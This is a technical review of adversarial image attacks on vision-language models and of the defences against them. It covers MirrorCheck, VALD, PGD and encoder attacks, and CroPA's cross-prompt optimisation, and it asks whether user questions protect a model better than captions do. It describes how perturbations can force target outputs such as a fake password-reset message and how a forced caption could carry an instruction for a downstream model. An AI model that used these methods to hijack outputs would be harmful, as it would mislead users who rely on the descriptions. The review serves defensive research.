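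### Drawing the caption and comparing

A detector only has to recognise that something is wrong, so that the operator can withhold the caption. The captioner itself doesn't have to be robust. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) detects attacks in three steps.

1. Ask the captioner for a caption as usual.
2. Give the caption to an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which draws a new picture from it.
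3. Compare the features of the two pictures, and flag the original if their cosine similarity is below a threshold.

If an attack makes a captioner describe a photograph of a horse as a bus, the image generated from that caption shows a bus and has little in common with the photograph.

Comparing the caption directly with the picture in CLIP is simpler, but was right only 51% to 62% of the time on test sets where guessing would score 50%. Fares and colleagues point out that models like CLIP are poor at word order and relationships. Another likely reason is that many of the attacks worked by matching CLIP-style features, so the altered picture and the false caption may match in CLIP. Feature matching could also fool step 3, so the detector uses several image encoders. A randomised version also picks the generator and the encoders at random and slightly changes the encoders' weights each time.

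The tests used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked pictures. Against the transfer attack AttackVLM, the randomised version classified 90% to 95% of pictures correctly on four captioners, and 92% to 99% when the attack also used queries. These figures combine missed attacks with false alarms, so 95% could mean that the detector flags 5% of clean pictures and misses 5% of attacks, or that it catches every attack and flags 10% of clean pictures.

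On MiniGPT-4, MirrorCheck's accuracy was only 67%. AttackVLM had changed that model's responses less than BLIP's, so there was less to detect. MirrorCheck detects captions that don't fit their pictures, so it can't detect a perturbation that leaves the caption nearly right. It should easily catch "Please reset your password", but it might miss a caption that correctly describes a street and leaves out the approaching car.

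Fares and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the whole system. The attacker must force a false caption and make the image generated from that caption resemble the altered picture. Gradients can't pass through the caption's discrete words, so they trained a small network to carry the gradient between the captioner and the image generator. With seven or more encoders, the detector was still right over 98% of the time.

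This is weak evidence because the test used only ten picture-target pairs and 100 PGD steps. Schlarmann and Hein's attack on OpenFlamingo was still weak after 100 steps, and the attacker's task here is harder. The full check takes about 15 seconds per picture, compared with 0.2 seconds for the caption alone. A faster setting takes 1.2 seconds but detects slightly less well.

### Comparing altered copies of the picture

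Withholding a caption stops the attacker's sentence but leaves the user without a description. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) also try to recover the correct caption.

VALD first makes ten copies of the picture with mild crops, hidden pixels, blur or JPEG compression. These changes hardly affect the features of a clean picture, but they often disrupt a perturbation. If the copies' features are close enough to the original's, VALD returns the ordinary caption. Otherwise, it captions the original and all ten copies. If the captions differ a lot, a language model without access to the picture combines them, keeping what appears in most of them.

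| Captioner | Clean pictures flagged | Attacked pictures detected |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.0% | 99.1–99.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 4.6% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.0% | 91.2–98.7% |

The ranges cover three attacks, including AttackVLM's image matching and the transfer attack M-Attack. Qwen3-VL has the lowest figure, but the attacks missed there probably did little to the captions. When Kadvil and colleagues skipped detection and combined the captions for every picture, the results were almost identical.

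False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If 50 of 1,000 pictures were attacked, VALD on LLaVA would catch all or nearly all of them but also flag about 38 clean ones, so only about 57% of its alarms would be real. If one picture in 1,000 were attacked, about 2% of its alarms would be real, and a detector that rejects every flagged picture would mostly reject harmless ones. VALD's false alarms mainly slow captioning, from 1.9 seconds to about 23, because the combined captions are just as good on clean pictures.

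Kadvil and colleagues measured how well VALD recovers the caption by computing how similar each caption was in meaning to a human one. The attacks on LLaVA in this table had a budget of 16/255.

| Defence | No attack | AttackVLM, image matching | MixAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.722 | 0.268 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| FARE | 0.672 | 0.570 | 0.586 | 0.517 |
| VALD | 0.723 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.673 |

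VALD recovers nearly all of the similarity lost to the attacks and does not worsen results on clean pictures. It appears much better than FARE, but the attacks used four times the perturbation budget FARE was trained for, and none were designed to defeat VALD.

M-Attack uses crops while computing the perturbation, so the perturbation withstands cropping. When Kadvil and colleagues used only crops in the defence, the similarity under M-Attack was 0.359, no better than the 0.360 without any defence. Blur alone raised it to 0.707. The mixture works because M-Attack accounts for only one of its four components. An attacker could average over all four, and the crop result suggests that such an attack might withstand the mixture too.

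If the perturbation survives in most copies, most captions will contain the same false content and the language model will keep it. Because the language model reads the captions, an attacker could also force a caption that contains an instruction for it, such as to ignore the other captions. Kadvil and colleagues tested neither possibility.

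## Do answers to questions hold up better than captions?

An operator has to install any of these defences, but a user who asks a question about the picture may get some protection without them, because the attacker hasn't altered the text of the question. Models produce captions without such text, so captions are the baseline. If an altered picture ruins the caption but the model still answers a question correctly, the text of the question may have helped.

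A correct answer after an attack can have several explanations. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a red bus so that the model captions it "A bird on a branch", but when a user asks "What colour is the bus?", the model still answers "Red". The word "bus" may have helped the language model use damaged features that still slightly resembled a bus, in which case the question did protect the model. But the attack may have disturbed only the features for the bus's shape and left those for its colour intact. Or the model may have guessed, and would have answered "Red" without the picture.

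### What Cui and colleagues compared

*On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023) compares captions with answers to questions on three models: LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use the language model Vicuna-13B, and BLIP-2, which uses Flan-T5. All the attacks were untargeted and used only the image encoder, so the results show how much output remains correct under attack, but not whether asking a question stops an attacker from forcing a chosen sentence.

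To test captions, they asked LLaVA to "Describe this image in a short sentence" and used a text encoder to compare the result with all the human captions in the test set. The caption counted as correct if the most similar human caption was one of that picture's own five. To test answers, they used five question sets:

- VQA V2 has questions about everyday photographs.
- ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions.
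- TextVQA has questions about writing that appears in pictures.
- POPE has yes/no questions about which objects are present.
- MME tests a broad range of perception and reasoning, and its score isn't a percentage.

The table shows LLaVA's results under PGD with a normal budget of 8/255 and a strong budget of 51/255, at which the noise is obvious. Retention is the score under attack divided by the clean score.

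| Test | Clean | Normal PGD | Strong PGD | Retention, normal | Retention, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (retrieval) | 36.58 | 13.10 | 3.76 | 36% | 10% |
| VQA V2 | 78.43 | 64.38 | 51.22 | 82% | 65% |
| ScienceQA | 71.59 | 68.77 | 64.75 | 96% | 90% |
| TextVQA | 62.14 | 51.44 | 40.27 | 83% | 65% |
| POPE | 85.55 | 73.13 | 58.97 | 85% | 69% |
| MME | 1,536 | 1,187 | 927 | 77% | 60% |

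The gap was even wider on the other two models. Under normal PGD, BLIP-2 kept 4% of its caption score and 76% of its VQA V2 score, while InstructBLIP kept 5% and 74%.

Cui and colleagues offer two explanations for why answers might hold up better than captions. A question may be about something the attack didn't target, and its text may supply information that the picture no longer provides. They also tested adding descriptions to prompts and splitting questions into simpler queries.

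They highlight that LLaVA-like models lost only 8.10% on ScienceQA, while the image encoders' own accuracy fell by 99.73%. This is weak evidence that the questions helped, because captions can also stay fairly accurate when the encoder's accuracy falls that far. Under the strong version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the accuracy of LLaVA's encoder at matching COCO pictures to captions fell from 63.32% to 0.94%, but LLaVA's caption score fell only from 36.58 to 29.84, without the help of a text query.

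### Different attacks for captions and questions

The main comparison used differently altered pictures for captions and questions. To spoil captions, the attack moved a picture's features away from the average of its five human captions. For questions, it moved them away from a phrase naming the main object, such as "a photo of a sheep", in VQA V2, and away from a caption generated by LLaVA in the other four question sets. The caption attack therefore targeted almost exactly what the caption test measured, while the question attacks targeted content that a question might not be about.

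Another test in the same paper gives a better baseline for VQA V2. Cui and colleagues used a generic prompt that asked each model to name the main object in the picture, and they made the perturbations the same way as for VQA V2. The encoder's scores are identical in the two tests, so the altered pictures were probably the same. Under normal PGD, LLaVA's accuracy at naming the object fell from 87.51% to 48.25%, so it kept 55% of its original accuracy. The corresponding figure for VQA V2 is 82%, so this baseline reduces the gap from 46 percentage points to 27.

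Some of the remaining gap probably comes from what the questions ask. In one example, LLaVA described an attacked photograph of a white cockatoo as a painting of a forest with strange creatures. When asked what animal it was, LLaVA answered "Human", but it correctly answered that the animal was white. When asked "How can you tell this is a tropical location?", it answered "Palm trees". The background may have survived the attack, as Cui and colleagues suggest, but palm trees are also an obvious guess when the question mentions a tropical location.

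Cui and colleagues support their explanation with a breakdown by question type. LLaVA's accuracy fell most on questions such as "What animal" and "What color", and least on questions that begin with words like "Is", "Has" or "Can", which they argue usually concern peripheral parts of the picture. But most of these are also yes/no questions, and guessing alone would produce the same pattern. Suppose an attack destroys all the visual information. Accuracy on "What animal is this?" might fall from 80% to 5%, while accuracy on "Is it raining?" might fall only from 90% to 50%, because a guess would be right about half the time.

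If the answers survived because the attack was aimed at something else, the protection comes from the attacker's choice of target rather than from the text. An attacker can target the answers instead, even without knowing the question. *QAVA* (2025) computes the perturbation using random questions unrelated to the picture. The altered pictures still misled models on questions that the attack hadn't used. The researchers can't yet explain why irrelevant questions work.

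### Guesses on yes/no questions

POPE shows how much guessing can inflate retention. Its questions ask whether a particular object is in the picture, and the right answer is "yes" about half the time, so a model can score about 50% by answering at random or by always answering "yes".

LLaVA's score of 58.97% under strong PGD is 69% of its clean score of 85.55%, which sounds robust. But only the part of each score above 50% is evidence that the model used the picture:

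(58.97 − 50) / (85.55 − 50) = 8.97 / 35.55 ≈ 25%

LLaVA's clean score is what it would get by answering 71% of the questions correctly and the rest at random. Under attack, that share fell to 18%.

| Model, strong PGD | POPE retention | POPE retention above 50% | Caption retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69% | 25% | 10% |
| BLIP-2 | 72% | 20% | 0.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 63% | 7% | 0.5% |

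Captions need no such correction, because a random caption almost never matches the right picture. The correction removes most, but not all, of the advantage that questions had on all three models. A larger advantage remains under normal PGD, where LLaVA retained 65% of its POPE score's margin above 50%, compared with 36% of its caption score.

The caption test is also much stricter. Even on clean pictures, LLaVA's captions passed it only 36.58% of the time. "A horse standing in a field" may correctly describe a picture and still be closer to a human caption of some other horse. If an attack removes details such as the colour of the horse and the fence behind it, the caption is more likely to fail, but the model can still correctly answer "Is there a horse in the picture?" Retention can therefore differ between the two tests even if the question's text doesn't help the model.

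### Questions that don't need the picture

On other question sets, a model can score far above chance without the picture, because the text may contain the answer or the language model may have learned it in training. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" as an example of the first case and "What is the capital of Nebraska?" as an example of the second. Its tests included the same version of LLaVA that Cui and colleagues attacked, so the two sets of results can be compared.

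| LLaVA-1.5-13B on ScienceQA | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean picture, *Are We on the Right Way* | 72.2 |
| Clean picture, Cui and colleagues | 71.59 |
| Normal PGD | 68.77 |
| No picture | 66.5 |
| Strong PGD | 64.75 |

LLaVA did slightly better with no picture than with a strongly attacked one. Random choice would score 24.2, so nearly all of LLaVA's success on ScienceQA comes from the text, and a clean picture adds only about 5 points. With 66.5 as the floor, LLaVA retained about 45% of the picture's contribution under normal PGD, compared with 36% for captions. The 45% is a rough estimate because the two groups may have used slightly different questions, and moving the floor by one point in either direction changes it to 31% or 54%.

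The retention of 96% is therefore little evidence that a question helps a model interpret an altered picture. Cui and colleagues note that the text of ScienceQA questions is often enough to find the answer. A user still benefits from a correct answer, but mostly on questions that didn't require the picture.

*Cambrian-1* (Tong, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a similarly small effect for models trained with 23 different image encoders and tested with and without pictures. On ScienceQA, the picture added less than 5%. On TextVQA, the models scored nearly 40% above random guessing without a picture, which is strange because the questions are about writing in the pictures.

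Much of LLaVA's 83% retention on TextVQA may come from answers already present in its prompt. According to *Cobra* (2024), LLaVA's default TextVQA prompt includes words that a separate text-recognition program found in the picture. Those words can contain the answer, and an attack on LLaVA's encoder can't alter them. Cui and colleagues probably used this prompt, because their clean score for LLaVA was 62.14, compared with 39.0 in *VEAttack*.

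VQA V2 probably has a considerable floor too. In the first version of the dataset, answering "yes" to every question that began with "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. The second version was meant to remove such patterns, but *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) shows that some remain. Cui and colleagues didn't run any of their question sets without the pictures, so the size of the floor in their VQA V2 test is unknown.

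### Newer models without a picture

More capable models may be better at answering without the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the pictures or videos from six widely used question sets and tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The study tested no attacks, but its result means an attack on one of these question sets could destroy all the visual information and the model would still appear fairly robust. For example, a model that scores 80% with pictures and 60% without them would be expected to keep 75% of its accuracy after such an attack.

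The wording of a text-only test also affects the score. GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when told that there was no picture and asked to guess than when the picture was left out without comment. The second version gives a fairer baseline, because an attacked model gets no such warning. The baseline can also fall below chance, as Tong and colleagues found when models answered the perception part of MME without pictures.

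Some question sets have a much lower floor. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the picture and 5–9% without it. If an attack lowered a model's score on such a set from 60% to 30%, and the floor was 7%, the model would retain 50% of its score, or about 43% after subtracting the floor from both scores. Guessing would therefore barely affect the comparison with captions.

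### The same attack on captions and questions

The encoder attack in *VEAttack* removes the mismatch between attack targets, because it doesn't use captions, labels or questions. It only makes the encoder's features as different as possible from those of the clean picture. The paper also tests VT-Attack, an earlier encoder attack. The table gives results for both on LLaVA-1.5-13B at 4/255, using 500 randomly chosen pictures per test.

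| Test | Clean score | *VEAttack* | Retention | VT-Attack | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 119.2 | 6.5 | 5% | 20.1 | 17% |
| Flickr30k captions, CIDEr | 77.1 | 5.7 | 7% | 14.6 | 19% |
| VQA V2 | 75.6 | 37.6 | 50% | 21.0 | 28% |
| TextVQA | 39.0 | 8.6 | 22% | 10.0 | 26% |

Answers still did better than captions, so mismatched targets can't fully explain the gap. But retention on TextVQA was only 22% to 26%, compared with 83% in the earlier test, which used twice the budget. A stronger attack and a prompt without the recognised words could both have contributed to the lower retention.

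The gap also depends on the attack. Under VT-Attack, VQA V2 retained only 11 percentage points more than COCO captions, compared with 44 under the other attack. VT-Attack did more damage to the answers and less to the captions. One possible reason is that an altered picture can add false information as well as remove true information. A model that would have correctly guessed "yes" with no picture may answer "no" because the altered features no longer resemble the object. An attacked model can therefore score lower than it would with text alone, as LLaVA seems to have done on ScienceQA. *VEAttack* includes no text-only scores, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 37.6 on VQA V2 came from the pictures.

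The paper also reports POPE results, but as F1 scores, which combine the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true objects the model finds. LLaVA's score fell from 84.1 to 44.7. Subtracting 50 to account for guessing would be wrong, because the F1 score for guessing depends on how often the model says "yes". On a balanced set, always answering "yes" gives 67, tossing a coin gives 50 and always answering "no" gives 0.

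*VEAttack* attributes the answers' greater robustness to how the language model distributes its attention. LLaVA's average attention weight was 0.10 on image features and 0.35 on the user's instructions when it wrote captions, compared with 0.08 and 0.47 when it answered VQA V2 questions. This fits the idea that the question's text helps. But the model may attend more to the question because the question specifies what to answer, so the higher weight doesn't show that the text made up for damage to the image.

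### The same score for captions and questions

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) comes closest to a matched comparison because it scores captions and answers the same way. An output counts as correct if it identifies the object originally in the picture. The paper tested LLaVA with a defence called R-Adapt, trained with different amounts of noise, on 300 COCO pictures with three questions each. The attack was V-Attack, Nie and colleagues' method for changing one concept into another, with a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps.

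| R-Adapt training budget | Captions that identify the object | Answers that identify the object |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 38.7% | 36.3% |
| 16/255 | 85.3% | 79.4% |

The questions gave no advantage at either setting. With only 300 pictures, the 2.4-point lead for captions could easily be chance, and even the 5.9-point lead is modest. The result is for a defended model and an attack on a single object, so it doesn't rule out a benefit on an undefended model or on questions about the rest of the scene. LLaVA and the models in the *VEAttack* test are also old. But the large gap that Cui and colleagues found did not appear when the question was about the attacked object and both tasks used the same criterion.

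## Does the text still help when the attack is optimised through the prompt?

The attacks that damaged captions more than answers were optimised against the encoder alone, without the user's question. An attacker who knows the question can instead include it in the prompt and run an end-to-end attack, searching for pixel changes that produce a wrong answer.

### Dense captions and answers in 2017

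Xu and colleagues ran targeted attacks of this kind on two question-answering models and on a dense captioner, DenseCap. DenseCap, which takes no question, proposes 1,000 regions of a picture, ranks them by confidence and writes a caption for each. Xu and colleagues left the regions where they were and tried to make DenseCap give every one the same target caption.

The two question-answering models, MCB and N2NMN, pick from a fixed list of common answers. The attacker chose the question and the target answer, and the attack had to make the model pick that answer.

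| Attack | What counts as success | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DenseCap, 5 targets on 1,000 pictures | One of the top five captions scores above 0.15 on METEOR | 99.65% |
| DenseCap, 1,000 targets on 5 pictures | The same | 97.24% |
| MCB, 6,000 question-answer pairs on 5 pictures | The model picks the target answer | 94.7–95.2% |
| N2NMN, the same pairs and pictures | The same | 94.3–96.2% |

Captions look slightly easier to force than answers, but their criterion is much looser because only one caption in five has to resemble the target. When the top caption had to match word for word, the attack succeeded on more than half the pictures for three of the five targets in the first row, and answers were easier to force than captions. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the question, because an answer is a single choice from a list, whereas a caption needs several correct words in a row.

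Xu and colleagues also allowed a generous root-mean-square change of up to 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, although the average change they needed was below 10.

### When the question gets in the attacker's way

The failures depended almost entirely on the target. In another test, Xu and colleagues tried ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 pictures. On each model, nine of the pairs worked on every picture and the tenth worked on none. For MCB, the answer that failed was "playing wii", in reply to a question about why a girl was standing with an object in each hand. For N2NMN, it was "japan", in reply to "Who manufactured this plane?"

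Xu and colleagues attribute such failures to a language prior, a model's tendency to give certain answers to a question whatever the picture shows. To test this, they paired questions with answers of the wrong type, such as a colour for a "how many" question. The attack's success rate fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. In one case, the attack aimed to make MCB answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?" It disrupted the model's prediction but did not produce the target, and the top answer was "yes" with a probability of only 4.2%.

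They also measured the prior directly for one question by asking both models "What sport is this?" about 5,000 unaltered pictures and counting the answers. The attack could force every answer that a model had given at least once, and the more common answers tended to reach higher probabilities under attack.

The text of a question protected these models only from answers that didn't suit the question. When Xu and colleagues picked 100 false answers that made sense for their questions, the attack succeeded every time on both models. A captioner has a similar limit even though it takes no question, because it rarely produces sentences unlike its training captions.

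### Untargeted attacks on a Flamingo-style model

Schlarmann and Hein, whose targeted attack made OpenFlamingo output a password message, also ran untargeted end-to-end attacks on the same model. They used two captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets, OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and VizWiz, whose questions were asked by blind people about their own photographs. Each test used 1,000 examples and 500 APGD steps. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions and accuracy for answers, all without example images.

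| Test | Clean | 1/255 | Retention | 4/255 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 84.01 | 9.59 | 11% | 1.69 | 2% |
| Flickr30k captions | 59.57 | 7.45 | 13% | 1.17 | 2% |
| OK-VQA answers | 34.72 | 1.92 | 6% | 1.14 | 3% |
| VizWiz answers | 17.94 | 3.05 | 17% | 2.06 | 11% |

The advantage that answers had under encoder-only attacks disappeared on OK-VQA at 1/255 and was only slight on VizWiz. Adding four unaltered example images hardly changed this, with retention at 1/255 then at 12% on COCO, 6% on OK-VQA and 20% on VizWiz.

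These percentages don't show that a question makes a model more vulnerable, because one wrong word can lower the two scores by different amounts. If an attack changes "A herd of horses grazing in a field" to "A herd of cows grazing in a field", the caption keeps most of its word sequences and some of its CIDEr score. If it changes the answer to "What animal is this?" from "horse" to "cow", the answer scores zero.

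The scores also have different floors. Shuffled human captions score about 3 on CIDEr, and subtracting that from both COCO scores lowers retention at 1/255 from 11% to 8%. Schlarmann and Hein didn't test the question sets without pictures, so the answer scores can't be corrected in the same way. Each VizWiz question also comes with ten human answers that often disagree. The attack pushed the model away from one of them, but the model could still earn credit by giving another.

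The absolute scores are more informative than the retention. An accuracy of 1.92% on OK-VQA means that the questions' wording gave the model almost no protection, however one scores captions. An attack through the prompt can even prevent a lucky guess. Suppose a model that cannot see the bus would guess "red" when asked about its colour. An attack that only scrambles the encoder's features may leave that guess unchanged, but an attack through the prompt can lower the probability of "red" after that question.

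The paper gives the prompt for both question sets as an image marker followed by "Short Answer:", with no question. The actual prompts presumably included the questions, since the model could hardly have answered a third of the OK-VQA questions without reading them, but this needs checking.

### One picture for many prompts

In these experiments, the attacker knew the exact question. A real attacker often won't, since the user may ask something else or word the question differently. *An Image is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studied whether one altered picture can force the same output under many prompts, using a method called CroPA (Cross-Prompt Attack).

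On OpenFlamingo, at a budget of 16/255, a picture optimised for a single prompt forced the answer "unknown" in only 22% of tests. Optimising the picture for ten prompts raised this to 62%, but 100 prompts brought no further gain. A user's wording therefore gives some protection from an attacker who optimised for different wording, but optimising for several prompts removes much of that protection.

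CroPA goes further by making the prompts harder during the search. CroPA adds a small change η to the prompt's embedding, the numbers that represent its tokens inside the language model, and solves

min_δ max_η L(x + δ, z + η, ŷ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the picture, z is the prompt, ŷ is the target text and L is the target's negative log-probability. The two changes pull in opposite directions.

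1. Pick one of the ten prompts at random.
2. Move each pixel value by a small step that makes the target more likely, and keep the result within the budget.
3. At regular intervals, move the prompt's embedding by a small step that makes the target less likely.
4. Repeat, and discard the changes to the prompts at the end.

Suppose changes to the picture have raised the probability of "unknown" to 0.9 after "Describe the content of this image." A change to the prompt's embedding then lowers it to 0.5, and the next pixel changes have to raise it again. The picture ends up producing "unknown" for a range of embeddings around each prompt. Luo and colleagues found that every changed token was still closest to its original word, so the search covers variations that no rewording of the prompt could produce.

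### Questions were easier to hijack than captioning prompts

Luo and colleagues tested CroPA on captioning prompts, classification prompts and two kinds of question. General questions, such as "Can you see a bus in the image?", are the same for every picture, so they carry no reliable information about any one picture. Specific questions come from VQA V2 and are about the individual picture, so they are text queries in the full sense.

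Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting CroPA*. The table gives success on OpenFlamingo at 16/255, with Luo and colleagues' result first and the repeat second. An attack counted as a success only if the output matched the target exactly.

| Target | General questions | Specific questions | Captioning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 92% / 96.8% | 98% / 98.8% | 34% / 42.0% |
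| "I am sorry" | 90% / 86.2% | 96% / 92.6% | 72% / 68.9% |
| "not sure" | 88% / 87.6% | 86% / 89.4% | 17% / 0.1% |
| "very good" | 95% / 96.2% | 97% / 98.6% | 27% / 25.4% |
| "too late" | 90% / 93.0% | 95% / 95.8% | 20% / 17.9% |
| "metaphor" | 96% / 98.4% | 99% / 99.4% | 62% / 58.4% |

Specific questions about the picture (middle column) were at least as easy to hijack as general ones for nearly every target, so they did not protect the model. Captioning prompts were the hardest to hijack by a wide margin. In the repeat, success rates ranged from 86% to 98% on general questions and from 0.1% to 69% on captioning prompts.

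The two sets of results agree closely, except for "not sure" on captioning prompts. But Mittal and colleagues used the original code and random seeds, so the agreement shows that the published method gives these numbers more than it independently confirms the finding. They also found that success on individual tasks rose and fell during the search, even as the overall rate improved, so the figure for one task can depend on when the search stops.

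OpenFlamingo can be forced to produce a target caption despite the low rates for captioning. Schlarmann and Hein forced "Please reset your password" on every picture at a quarter of this budget, using one known prompt and requiring only that the output contain the target. CroPA's captioning prompts are also far more varied than "Output:" and include requests for a headline, a book title and a description for the radio.

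The mix of prompts used in the search may also have favoured questions. Luo and colleagues list roughly twice as many general questions as captioning prompts, and they don't say how they divided the ten training prompts between the tasks. If most were questions, the image was optimised more for questions than for captioning.

### Is the target simply too short for a caption?

"Unknown" is a natural answer to many questions but an odd caption for a photograph, so a short target might suit answers better than captions for reasons unrelated to protection. Luo and colleagues also tested longer targets and violent words, so we can check whether length is the cause. These are CroPA's results on OpenFlamingo, again at 16/255.

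| Target | Words | General questions | Captioning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kidnap" | 1 | 94% | 81% |
| "suicide" | 1 | 84% | 78% |
| "bomb" | 1 | 80% | 70% |
| "unknown" | 1 | 92% | 34% |
| "not sure" | 2 | 88% | 17% |
| "I am sorry" | 3 | 90% | 72% |
| "I cannot answer" | 3 | 58% | 20% |
| "I do not know" | 4 | 70% | 4% |
| "I need a new phone" | 5 | 83% | 70% |

Target length doesn't explain the gap. The longest target, "I need a new phone", worked on 70% of captioning prompts, while "not sure" worked on 17% and "I do not know" on 4%. One-word targets worked on 34% to 81%.

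The results fit better with the idea that an attack's success depends on how well the target suits the prompt. "Not sure", "I do not know" and "I cannot answer" are replies to a question, and all three did badly as captions. "Kidnap" and "bomb" could at least be titles or labels. Some captioning prompts invite a first-person remark, such as "If this image could speak, what would it say?", but too few do to account for a rate of 70%.

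Luo and colleagues conclude that neither the meaning nor the length of a target is likely to matter. They point out that "not sure" is a sensible reply but succeeds less often than "metaphor" on average across the four tasks. However, most of that difference came from classification and captioning, where "not sure" is not a sensible reply. On general questions, the two targets were only eight points apart, at 88% and 96%.

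Mittal and colleagues suggest that abstract targets such as "too late" and "not sure" do badly because they have little visual meaning. But "metaphor" is just as hard to picture, and it worked on about 60% of captioning prompts. Plausibility remains the best available guess at the cause, but neither paper tested it by measuring how likely the model was to produce each target before the attack.

A test with example images supports the same conclusion. Mittal and colleagues took images optimised without examples in the prompt and tested them with two examples added. The success rate for the target output "unknown" dropped from 42.0% to 3.0% on captioning prompts but stayed at 99% on specific questions. The examples may have shown the model what a caption looks like, making a one-word caption less likely. Luo and colleagues found a much smaller drop, from 34% to 26%, so the size of this effect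 is uncertain.

The gap also depends on the model. It almost disappears on BLIP-2, where CroPA forced "unknown" on 86% of general questions and 84% of captioning prompts. This suggests that a question does not in itself make a model easier to hijack.

Some of the gap on OpenFlamingo may be due to a weak search. Mittal and colleagues used an image generator to draw the target "bomb" and added a loss term that pulls the image encoder's internal features towards those of the drawing. Success on captioning prompts rose from 67.0% to 90.6%, slightly above the 90.0% for general questions. Some of the figures for the weaker attacks also appear among the paper's BLIP-2 results for other targets, so the improvement may be smaller or larger than reported.

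The order of the tasks reverses when the attack has no target. Luo and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful if it changed the output at all. With ten prompts, CroPA changed 79% of captions, 77% of answers to specific questions and 62% of answers to general ones. A caption counts as changed if a single word differs, whereas many of the general questions have only two likely answers, "yes" and "no". Captioning therefore looks like the least robust task by this criterion, but the most robust when the attack has to produce a target text.

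### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would compare a captioning prompt with a question using the same pictures, budget, number of steps and limit on output length, and would score both outputs the same way. Mittal and colleagues capped outputs at five tokens and used a setting that favours short outputs, which suits answers better than captions.

The comparison needs a perturbation budget at which the attack succeeds only some of the time. At 4/255, the password message succeeded on every OpenFlamingo picture, so no question could have raised the success rate. At 1/255 it succeeded on about half, so a question could measurably help or harm the attack. The search also has to run until success levels off for both prompts, since stopping early could understate success on whichever task takes longer.

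The target should be equally likely under both prompts before the attack, which researchers can check by computing its probability on unaltered pictures. Suppose "unknown" has a probability of one in a thousand after a question and one in ten million after a captioning prompt. Its negative log-probabilities are then 6.9 and 16.1, so the attack on the caption starts much further from its goal. Testing several targets, some more natural as answers and some as captions, would show whether success depends on the task or on how plausible the target is.

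A text-only control is also necessary. In a targeted test, it shows how often the model gives the target without a picture, and in an untargeted test, how many correct answers come from guessing.

The last requirement is to optimise pictures for one prompt and test them on another. Five combinations separate the possible effects of the text.

| Picture optimised for | Tested with | What the success rate shows |
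|---|---|---|
| A captioning prompt | The same prompt | The baseline |
| A captioning prompt | A reworded captioning prompt | The cost to the attacker of any change in wording |
| A captioning prompt | A question about the picture | The cost of a question the attacker didn't expect |
| A question about the picture | The same question | Whether the question helps when the attacker knows it |
| A question about the picture | A captioning prompt | Whether the effect works in both directions |

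Suppose the first four rates are 80%, 60%, 35% and 80%. Rewording alone lowers the attack's success rate by 20 percentage points, and the unexpected question lowers it by another 25. But the question gives no protection once the attacker has prepared for it. Repeating the third test with an equally long question about a different picture would show whether the protection comes from relevant content or just from extra text.

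The test also needs enough pictures to distinguish a real effect from chance. With success rates near 50% and 100 pictures per condition, chance could easily produce a difference of 14 percentage points. With 400 pictures, that falls to about 7, and using the same pictures in every condition should reduce it further. Mittal and colleagues needed more than six hours on one large graphics card to run CroPA on 50 pictures, so 400 would take at least two days per attack.
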